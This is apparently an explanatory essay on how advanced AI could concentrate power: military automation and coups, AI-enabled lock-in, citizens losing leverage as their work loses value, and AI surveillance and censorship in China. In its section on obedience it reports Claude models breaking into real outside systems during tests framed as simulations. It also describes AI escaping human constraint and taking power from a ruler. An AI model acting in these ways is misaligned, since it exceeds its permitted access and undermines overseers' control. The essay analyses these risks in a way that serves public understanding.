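To divide control of military AI, Forethought recommends that armies use systems from several independent projects and that no individual command enough machines to stage a coup. Each human officer could control a small group of weapons, or orders to large groups could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto them. More speculatively, autonomous weapons could be designed not to fire on the country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to respond to any domestic uprising. People should also be able to turn the weapons off without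 relying on the AI's judgement.

AI companies should also train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty. Outside auditors should be able to examine the models, training data and code. Security rules should bind even the most senior executives, and several independent groups should have access to the strongest systems. Forethought would avoid a single national AI project unless other dangers made it necessary, because everyone would then depend on one supplier that nobody else could check.

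A rule that machines must follow the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. If the machines defer to a committee, the committee could use them to take power. If they interpret the law themselves, somebody may find a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously, and commanders may not accept robots that overrule them. Forethought's best answer is to test the models beforehand on a huge number of strange cases. This would help, but the crisis that occurs may be one that nobody thought to test.

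A powerful leader could also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some are hard for one side to cancel, such as conditions in a contract between a company and a government. It adds that many people who would seize power if it were easy won't attempt it if it is hard. Both replies depend on independent companies, courts or legislatures still having some power, so they offer little to people in an established autocracy. Davidson told AXRP that the problem there "sometimes feels a bit hopeless".

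### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were to join in June.

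This shows that exclusive access is possible in practice. A private company had a tool that governments cared about, and it chose who could use it to defend themselves. But the company's lead was short. On 30 April, about three weeks after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to the company's model at finding security flaws, and that it was already generally available. Both models had completed a simulated attack on a company's network, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the network had no active defences.

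By September the restriction had changed. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic's public Fable 5.1 and restricted Mythos 5.1 were the same model with different safeguards, so everyone could use the model but vetted users were allowed to do more with it. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

None of this shows that Anthropic was close to being able to take over a country. Breaking into computers is only part of a coup as long as soldiers are human. Anthropic also gave the model first to those who protect important systems, as Forethought recommends for AI with these abilities. But Forethought sees a greater danger in a few insiders using a model without supervision, and a list of partner organisations reveals little about that. The state had not lost control of the company either. In 2026 the US government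 issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Why machine-backed rule might last

Most dictatorships eventually have to replace a dictator, and they often change when they do. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treats succession as one of the main weaknesses of totalitarian rule. Stalin's successors stopped the mass terror, and Mao's allowed private business. Each new leader needs allies and may not share the old leader's beliefs.

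*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove this weakness. Software doesn't age. A regime could store a detailed description of its goals, keep many copies, and compare them to correct errors. It could then have AI officials pursue those goals, and check each official against a stored original to make sure it hadn't changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

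Defection would also threaten the ruler less, since fewer people would be able to stage a coup. Forethought adds that a ruler could replace even the allies who helped him take power, so that he no longer owed anyone anything.

These arguments show that very long rule might be possible, but not that it is likely. The ruler would have to decide exactly what he wanted for all time and trust machines to carry it out after his death. Until he did so, his heirs and generals would have a strong reason to fight over who commanded the machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Obedient machines could explain why mutiny, strikes and resistance by officials would fail, but not why foreign states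 would fail to intervene or outcompete the regime. To explain that, Forethought relies on the further possibility that very fast AI progress would let one country dominate all the others.

### Would the machines obey him?

A ruler would have to trust his machines before he dismissed his soldiers. Machines that carried an order too far could be as dangerous to him as machines that refused it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that their instructions presented as simulations.

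Some of the Chinese ruling party's own writers have voiced this fear. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI improvement, AI might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. The essay called for AI to remain under human control at all times and warned that mistakes by military AI could make a conflict escalate quickly.

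*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in an outlet this authoritative. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, with no policy change behind it, and that the essay doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Two months earlier, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

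That November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The agreement might prevent an accidental war, but one loyal general approving every strike would satisfy it. It would protect citizens from their own government only if many people were involved and were free to refuse.

Fear of disobedient machines may make rulers cautious, but it doesn't protect their subjects if it comes too late. Forethought points out that a ruler might wrongly believe his AI was loyal, use it to take power, and then lose that power to the AI. His subjects would then be ruled by the AI instead. It is difficult to know whether a model will obey, and tests of whether models refuse coercive orders apply only to the models and orders tested.

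Perfectly obedient machines have a different weakness, because they might obey whoever captured them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a successful cyber-attack could let the attacker disable a country's weapons or take control of them. To turn a human army against its own government, an enemy would have to win over its officers.

Machines would also make a ruler dependent on the people who supply and repair them. A company that could update or disable an army's software would have a hold over him like the one Weber's armed vassals had over their lord. This would constrain a ruler who imports his AI. A ruler who can seize the company or threaten its engineers is in a stronger position, especially if AI can eventually do the engineers' work.

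Full military automation may also be a long way off. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots can't replace soldiers until they can do the same work, and Forethought accepts that this would require significant technical progress.

One argument is that a ruler wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other troops stayed out of the way. Davidson suggests that 10 percent of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a crisis. Human soldiers might be less willing to stand aside if they faced robots. In Singh's account, soldiers hold back partly because they don't want to kill their comrades, and that concern wouldn't apply to destroying robots.

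## What happens to citizens' leverage when a state no longer needs their work?

Most people never serve in an army or a ministry. Their leverage over the government comes mainly from their work, which produces the wealth the state taxes and which they can withhold. Advanced AI could remove much of that leverage even in a country whose soldiers were all human, because machines would produce most of the taxable wealth.

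### How work turns into bargaining power

A government that lives on taxes gains when its people earn more, so it has a selfish reason to build schools and run courts that businesses trust. It also needs most people to pay without being forced, since if it had to send police to every household, it would soon spend more than it raised. Workers can exploit the same dependence more quickly by striking. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) describes how a strike helped bring about Sweden's voting reform of 1909. In November 1918, labour protests in Sweden frightened the upper classes into accepting a fuller democracy.

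Work gives people leverage only if they can withhold it and act together. Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of slaves, but slaves who refused to work risked a flogging or death.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rich elites gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution, even though they knew the poor would use it to tax them. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". As the vote spread in Britain, taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

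According to Acemoglu and Robinson, an elite that fears revolt can't always keep power by handing out money instead of extending the vote, because the poor can threaten revolt only some of the time and everyone knows the payments will stop when the threat passes. Extending the vote solves this by giving the majority control over future taxes. But where the poor are so well organised that they threaten revolt often, they can trust the payments to continue, so the elite can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before democracy.

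### The price of preventing a revolt

A simplified version of the idea shows what AI might change. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability $p$ and destroys a share $m$ of the country's output $Y$. Rebels who win get whatever is left, and rebels who lose get nothing. The smallest concession that prevents a revolt is then

$$p(1-m)Y$$

In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model a revolt always succeeds, and the amount it destroys varies. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

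| Situation | $p$ | $m$ | $Y$ | Smallest concession | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 0.4 | 0.25 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Machines make revolt much harder | 0.05 | 0.25 | 100 | 3.75 | 3.75% |
| Output also grows tenfold | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 37.5 | 3.75% |

In the last row, people are a quarter richer than at the start, but the elite's part has grown from 70 to 962.5. Output would have to grow eightfold just to get people back to the 30 they had before.

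The formula treats the population as one person who doesn't mind risk and has nothing to fear from losing. Real rebels may be shot, so they would settle for less. Winning might also be worth very little if the owners of the data centres could wipe their systems before rebels reached them. If $m$, the share destroyed, is 0.9 and $p$ is still 0.4, the smallest concession falls from 30 to 4, even though the army is as likely to change sides as before.

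The formula also leaves out strikes, which cost an elite money whether or not a revolt follows. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that European elites gave up wealth and power partly because unrest disrupted industry. AI could reduce elites' fear of such disruption as well as their fear of revolt. Carvalho presents this as part of a worst case, not a forecast.

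### Did elites really concede out of fear?

Some of the history fits. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, after which Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands made democratic reforms.

The broader record gives the theory less support. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and asked whether the rulers had chosen it, either to avert revolution or for some other reason, such as winning a war. Depending on the definition of democracy, at least one of these explanations probably fitted 22 to 39 percent of cases. Rulers' mistakes probably contributed to 67 to 85 percent. In Chile, for example, Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity and lost a vote he had called. Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri started a war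 and lost it. Treisman also cites a study of sixteen Western cases that found significant evidence of fear of revolution in only two.

If Treisman is right that democracy often results from rulers' mistakes, the need to prevent revolt explains less of its spread than Acemoglu and Robinson thought. But a ruler loses power through a mistake only if somebody can take advantage of it. Pinochet's decision to hold a referendum, which he lost, helped end his rule because his opponents could organise and his colleagues were willing to desert him. A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation could ignore such a defeat.

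Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept that fear doesn't explain why British women got the vote. They credit changing values, and suggest that values could be decisive because votes for women didn't threaten the fortunes of the rich. That leaves some room for optimism about AI. In an economy ten times larger, keeping everyone comfortable might cost so little that the elite would do it out of ordinary decency. But people would then depend on the elite's goodwill, and giving them a vote that let them tax away the elite's fortune would be as threatening to the elite as ever.

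### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can remove or threaten whoever is in power. If AI did every job better and more cheaply, people would no longer bring in money. The state would then have no financial reason to fund schools, for example, even if parents still wanted human teachers. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

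Drago and Laine take the idea from rentier states, which live on income from a resource, usually oil, and so depend little on taxing their people. The resource curse is the claim that such countries tend to end up with poorer people and worse government. AI could have a similar effect if a few companies earned most of the money and the state got most of its revenue by taxing them. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norway is still one of the best-governed countries in the world, so the share of revenue can't be the only factor.

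Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Eibl and Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014 and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, where the sultan had faced such a threat, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money.

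This fits the formula well, since the two countries had similar incomes but differed in how much their rulers had to fear. The formula is bad news for people under an AI-backed autocrat, because Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt hopeless. They think a country probably has to be a democracy already to escape the curse. They also expect AI to be worse than oil, because an oil state still needs some people to run the wells and the ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, while AI wouldn't run out.

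### Losing influence without a villain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the state even if nobody set out to take it from them. People influence a government openly, by voting, but also without trying, because it can't function without them. This unplanned influence is easy to overlook because every state so far has been subject to it.

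Kulveit and colleagues point to the state's need for taxpayers, for soldiers who might refuse orders, and for judges and officials who use discretion when they apply the law. If AI did all this work, people would have less influence. Laws might even become too complicated for anyone to use without a machine's help.

Governments would still have good reasons to replace human officials with AI. A country that didn't might fall behind a rival that did, and machines cost less and don't take bribes. At first, crime could fall and public services could improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

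Drago and Laine expect powerful people to stay in charge, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think those people might lose control too, since each would have to hand over more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. They describe how this could happen but don't estimate how likely it is.

Pensioners are a counterexample to both accounts. Most of them don't work and can't strike, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote and parties need their votes to win elections. This suggests that the vote can protect people after their work has lost its value, as long as elections still decide who governs. However, pensioners have never had to defend the vote on their own. Workers expect to retire one day, and many police officers have retired parents, so both groups have reasons to side with pensioners.

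### What the evidence on oil shows

The analogy with oil is useful because researchers can test it. Ross (2015), a review of hundreds of studies, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy, although the link varies considerably between regions.

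The best-known challenge to the idea that oil makes countries less democratic is *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011). Haber and Menaldo suspected that the cause was something else about oil-rich countries, such as weak institutions that existed before the oil. They followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such effect, and many of their tests suggested that countries became slightly more democratic.

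In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis on the same data. They agreed that there was no strong sign of a resource curse before the 1970s, but found a marked one from about 1980. After that, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. Haber and Menaldo had noted that most resource-rich countries grew more democratic over the long run. Andersen and Ross replied that countries without oil had moved much further toward democracy.

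They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and only then could a dictator rely on oil revenue. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, support this explanation. They also found a large resource curse, and traced it to changes in government revenue rather than to resource income as such.

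AI profits alone wouldn't free a government from depending on its people, because the government would also have to collect the money. An AI company can often record its profits in a country with low taxes. Most governments might then lose income tax as jobs disappeared and get little in return, which would leave them poor instead of independent of their citizens. Carvalho expects such a government to make a deal with the AI companies for the money it needs, and the companies to gain a say in how it is spent.

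The research on oil also deals mainly with whether dictatorships become democracies, and much less with whether democracies that find oil lose their freedom. The examples of democracies finding oil are more encouraging. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, long before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. In Guyana, which found oil much more recently, Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, see no fundamental political change of the kind the resource curse predicts.

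Norway shows that a good democracy can survive large oil revenues. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes after the oil arrived, and the state still needed them as soldiers and nurses. No country has yet tested whether a democracy can survive when the state doesn't need its people's work at all.

### Is AI enough like oil?

Whoever controls an oil field controls its income, but AI is a technology that competitors can copy and improve. If many companies offer similar models, competition should push prices down towards cost. Most of the benefit would then go to users, leaving no large profits for a ruler to live on. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download, and Carvalho thought this made such a future markedly more likely.

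He didn't think it was certain. The best systems may still need enormous computing power, a government may restrict who can run them, and the profits may move to companies that build services on top of the models, as they moved to Google and Amazon after the internet boom.

The objection is right about profits but weaker when applied to workers. However cheap AI became, a person competing with it would find it hard to earn a living. Income would go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as land, energy and chips, and a state could tax them instead of workers. Cheap AI would help people who could use it to produce things for themselves or to organise, but it wouldn't make strikes disruptive if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

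### Labour's share of income

If workers are already losing ground, the share of national income that goes to them should be falling. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures showing a fall from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Sources differ in what they count as pay, and the trend depends heavily on the starting year. Worldwide, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), the share of companies' income that went to labour fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012.

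Today's AI can't have caused declines that ended by 2019. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether AI's effect on jobs shows up yet in economy-wide figures. It also notes that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income comes from housing and companies' higher margins, neither of which has much to do with machines replacing workers.

Forecasts depend on how easily AI can replace people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) measures this with $\sigma$, which is how readily firms switch from labour to AI as AI gets cheaper. In its model, more AI lowers labour's share of income only if $\sigma$ is above 1. Below 1, people and machines complement each other enough that labour's share rises. Even above 1, wages can rise while labour's share falls, as in the revolt example, where people ended up richer with a smaller part of the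 total.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* simulates a large shock in which machines take over a further 10 percent of the private sector's tasks. Labour's share of income in the European Union falls by 8 to 10 percentage points, more than it fell worldwide over 37 years. Workers would still receive roughly half of all income or more, and a general strike would still stop a country. They would lose that power only if automation were nearly complete. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats full automation as plausible but says it hasn't happened yet.

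Labour's share of national income is also only a rough guide to leverage, which depends on how much stops when people stop working. Power-station workers earn a tiny part of national income but can cut off the electricity. If AI replaced workers in a few vital industries, a government could lose its fear of strikes there well before labour's share changed much.

### Would a state keep paying?

Taxing AI is the most obvious remedy. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on sales of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The country where people used the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue. The cloud firms that run the models would check the token count. If they couldn't verify it, they would apply a standard rate and, as a last resort, inspect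 the system.

The tax would cover only final customers, to avoid discouraging businesses from using AI. That works while people do most of the buying, but the tax would raise little if machines came to trade mainly with each other. Irwin and colleagues also list people running models on their own computers as an unsolved problem, and worry that countries with the leading AI companies could block the tax.

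A token tax would also make the government depend on AI revenue, the condition Drago and Laine warn about. It would replace the money workers used to bring in without replacing their leverage. Irwin and colleagues recognise this danger and want such laws passed before governments lose the incentive to pass them.

Broad ownership might last longer. If every citizen owned shares in AI companies, or a public fund like Norway's held them, people would receive income without working. But shares are legal claims, so their value depends on courts enforcing them. Drago and Laine would rather build technology that keeps people useful and lets many people control AI. If someone ran a capable model at home, the state would have to physically seize it to take it away. But keeping people useful may not be possible if machines become better at everything.

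Any of these arrangements would face the problem Acemoglu and Robinson described, that a promise made under pressure is hard to believe once the pressure has gone. They could treat the vote as a lasting solution in 2000 because their model assumed that nobody could take it back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) dropped that assumption. In the later model, the rich may overthrow a democracy if it taxes them heavily. They are more likely to do so where inequality is high, and it would be extremely high in an economy where a few people owned most of the machines.

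Alaska shows that a state can cut payments to its citizens even when they can vote. Since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. The dividend survived, and politicians have fought elections over its size ever since. Alaskans could vote out anyone who cut it, but people without work or any real chance of revolt would have little to bargain with if their votes stopped counting.

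## Does AI let a state watch and silence its people?

People who could no longer strike could still protest, but they would have to find one another first. Most opposition movements begin with a few people who find that they agree and then recruit others. A government that could identify those few early, and delete what they wrote before many people read it, would have less to fear from the people who might have joined them. Several governments already use AI to do both, and China publishes enough purchasing records that researchers have been able to measure some of the effects.

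### Making people legible

The political scientist James C. Scott called a society legible to the extent that its government can see, record and measure it. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how rulers gave people permanent surnames, drew up land registers and imposed standard weights and measures. Before that, a tax collector in an unfamiliar village had to ask local people who owned what, and they had good reasons to mislead him. Governments also need a legible society to vaccinate children and pay pensions. But Sania and colleagues summarise Scott as arguing that states have centralised information because administrative control depends on it.

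Close monitoring used to need an enormous staff. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million, which together made roughly one for every sixty people. Computers later made it cheap to store messages and recordings, but people still had to go through them.

Language models can do most of the work of monitoring what people say. Suppose a government recorded everything 10 million people said, at 15,000 words per person per day. Reading the transcripts would take about 1.25 million people working full time. A small language model that cost 10 cents per million tokens could read them for about $20,000 a day, or $7 million a year. Reading would no longer be an obstacle, though recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra, and acting on it would cost more still.

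### Enforcing every rule

Cheap monitoring makes it practical to enforce even petty rules. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a system that officials ordered for Zhangjiang, in Shanghai's Pudong district. According to the procurement document, the system would use cameras and drones to find illegally parked cars, unlicensed street sellers and badly parked bicycles, and enforce the law automatically. The document doesn't make clear how enforcement would work, but a drone might issue a ticket, or the system might identify a car's owner and send an electronic fine.

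A government could use AI to enforce its laws on speech and assembly as thoroughly as its parking rules, and that would be a much greater threat to liberty. Most laws have always gone partly unenforced, and some changes that people later welcomed began as crimes that nobody punished. In late 1978, eighteen farmers in the Chinese village of Xiaogang secretly and illegally agreed to divide their collective's land into family plots. Their next harvest was far bigger. Sympathetic officials let the arrangement continue, and within a few years it was national policy. If the authorities had enforced the ban perfectly, they would have ended the experiment before anyone could see that it worked.

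Dissent also depends on gaps in surveillance. Someone who privately doubts the government has to be able to say so to a friend before either of them can act on it.

Lax enforcement also does harm, because it protects violent husbands and corrupt officials as well as reformers. And if everyone breaks some rule, the police can pick whom to punish. Ulysses Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address as US president that strict enforcement was the best way to get bad laws repealed, which may be right where angry voters can change the law. But an autocrat can enforce the ban on criticism strictly and use the other laws only against people he dislikes.

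### Face recognition and unrest in China

It is hard to tell whether surveillance reduces unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, partly solved this problem for face recognition in China. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a worldwide database of news reports. They combined these with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, about 28,000 of them between AI firms and the police or other public security agencies.

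They first asked whether unrest led local police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a figure usually varies.

That could be because booming cities have both more protests and more money for technology. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, since a thunderstorm may keep a crowd at home but gives the police no reason to buy software. An algorithm chose from 18 weather measures and their combinations those that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The unrest explained by the weather still led to more purchases, with an effect of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

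They then asked whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more AI. Their main estimate was

$$\text{effect of weather on unrest} = 0.92 - 0.23A$$

where $A$ is how far the local police's stock of AI was above average, in standard deviations. One extra standard deviation of AI therefore reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where police had bought cameras alongside the AI, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no such difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools.

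Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small sign that rulers can replace some of the staff they depend on. Firms that won a police contract after unrest were producing about 49 percent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. In this industry, spending on repression seems to have funded innovation, which autocracies often discourage.

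The evidence on unrest is weaker than the evidence on purchases. Police AI was not placed at random, although the weather was random, and Beraja and colleagues say they can't directly estimate how AI affects unrest. In their estimate that included cameras, well-equipped places had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because police had bought equipment where they expected trouble. The main estimate of a one-quarter reduction is only weakly statistically significant, although the significance is stronger in some versions.

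Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. The counts depend on news reports, so they would fall if police got better at keeping unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone, and that their counts closely match those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia. They don't claim China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

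### Language models in censorship and policing

Those data end before language models came into wide use. Ryan and colleagues found that by 2025 AI was doing much of the online censorship in China, where the law makes internet companies police their own users. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built censorship systems that can delete a post within seconds, and they sell these systems to smaller companies. Tencent's system also assigns risk scores to users and can monitor group chats at work.

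Human censors still handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements and found companies still recruiting them. Commercial models are also poor at Uyghur and Tibetan, so the state is paying for models that can monitor minority languages.

Chinese censors delete posts, and Chinese rules also require recommendation systems to promote the party's values. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a shift from removing forbidden opinions to shaping what people think, partly through chatbots that follow the party line.

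Many police departments announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek's model to their systems. In Shanghai, prosecutors use a model that recommends charges and sentences. If it recommends prosecution and a prosecutor wants to drop the case, he has to explain why and get a senior official's approval. Systems like this limit officials' freedom as well as the public's, because a prosecutor can no longer quietly let a protester go.

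Much of this evidence comes from procurement documents, company claims and police announcements, which often describe what officials hoped for rather than what works. Ryan and colleagues think generative AI is still at an early stage in city surveillance. They think it worsens existing dangers in the courts more than it creates new ones. Chinese prosecutors already had a conviction rate of 99.7 percent in 2024.

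OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) discusses a banned user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against the government's critics. The reports described 300 operators in one province using Chinese AI models to monitor and profile people. According to the reports, operators had also published a fake obituary of a dissident, Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone. False rumors of his death did spread online in 2023.

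The reports, which OpenAI couldn't fully verify, described mixed results. Some dissidents apparently stopped posting. But of the more than 50,000 posts one unit made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. Even with AI, the harassment needed hundreds of staff, and most of it reached few people.

Democracies use some of the same technology. Brazil's courts have more than 140 AI programs, some built on language models, for tasks such as finding precedents and drafting documents. But a Brazilian defendant can appeal to judges the government doesn't control, while defence lawyers in Shanghai don't learn what data an earlier case-handling system relied on.

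Independent courts help only if people know whom to sue. Sania and colleagues found that systems run by many separate bodies can escape oversight because responsibility is spread between a company, police forces and individual users. One of their cases is the licence-plate readers that local American police buy from Flock Safety. They also found that systems under central security agencies often faced no formal oversight.

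### A thousand organisers among ten million people

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million people are organising against the government. The police run a detector that catches 99 percent of organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 990 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}000 = 99{,}990$$

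The police now have about 101,000 names, and fewer than one in a hundred is an organiser.

This list would be almost useless if the police had to prove each case to an independent court. A coercive state can tolerate the list's errors more easily, because most of the harm falls on people who can't complain. It can refuse passports to people on the list or send an officer to visit their parents, instead of imprisoning them all.

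The list still deters people, even though nearly everyone on it is innocent. An organiser is 99 times as likely to be on it as anyone else, so staying out of politics is much safer. The deterrent stops working if the errors depend on something people can't change. If a detector flags people for being Uyghur, they gain little by staying loyal. Early versions of the policing platform used in Xinjiang wrongly classed some people as high risk, and Ryan and colleagues report that police had orders to follow it without question.

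The police could set the detector to flag fewer people, but then they would miss more organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that autocrats can't escape this choice between creating a backlash by flagging too many innocent people and leaving real threats undetected. China's government has swung between the two.

Cheap AI could make the choice easier by checking the names on the list. If an officer spent two days on each person, checking everyone would keep about 900 officers busy for a year. If an AI system could go through a person's messages and travel records for a dollar, it could check everyone for about $100,000. The table shows the possible effect, using invented figures for the stricter detector and the second checks.

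| Method | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Stricter detector (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 9,999 | 7% |
| Original, then a second check with unrelated errors | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Original, then a second check that clears only half of the innocent | 980 | 20 | 49,995 | 2% |

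The third row assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and that its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The fourth is probably closer to what would happen if both checks used the same records. A man who looks suspicious because his brother is an organiser will look suspicious the second time too. To do much better, the police would need new evidence, such as a conversation between the suspect and an AI posing as a fellow dissident.

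If the second check worked well, it would spare about 99,000 innocent people. It would also let the government concentrate on the real organisers while provoking less anger, so the opposition could be worse off even though fewer people suffered.

### What fear does to the data

All these figures depend on good data. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued that AI could mislead dictators by confirming what they already believe. Frightened people hide what they think, so a system trained on their behaviour learns from misleading data. Democracies also use biased systems, but the people harmed can protest and the press can report the harm. A dictator who has silenced such people may never find out that the system is wrong.

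In Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell conceded that his essay had only made "plausibility claims". He recommended work by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had tested a similar argument on Chinese censorship data. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there was more prior censorship and repression. People who expect punishment write fewer critical posts, so the AI has fewer examples to learn from.

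The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that a government could add posts from freer platforms such as X to its training data, although people write differently there. Today's language models are already trained on a lot of foreign text, so they may recognise criticism that rarely appears on Chinese sites, but they would still have trouble with very new slang.

Fear also distorts some kinds of data more than others. People can lie about their opinions, but hiding where they went or whom they phoned is much harder. AI could therefore make a ruler very good at finding organisers but leave him ignorant of why people listen to them.

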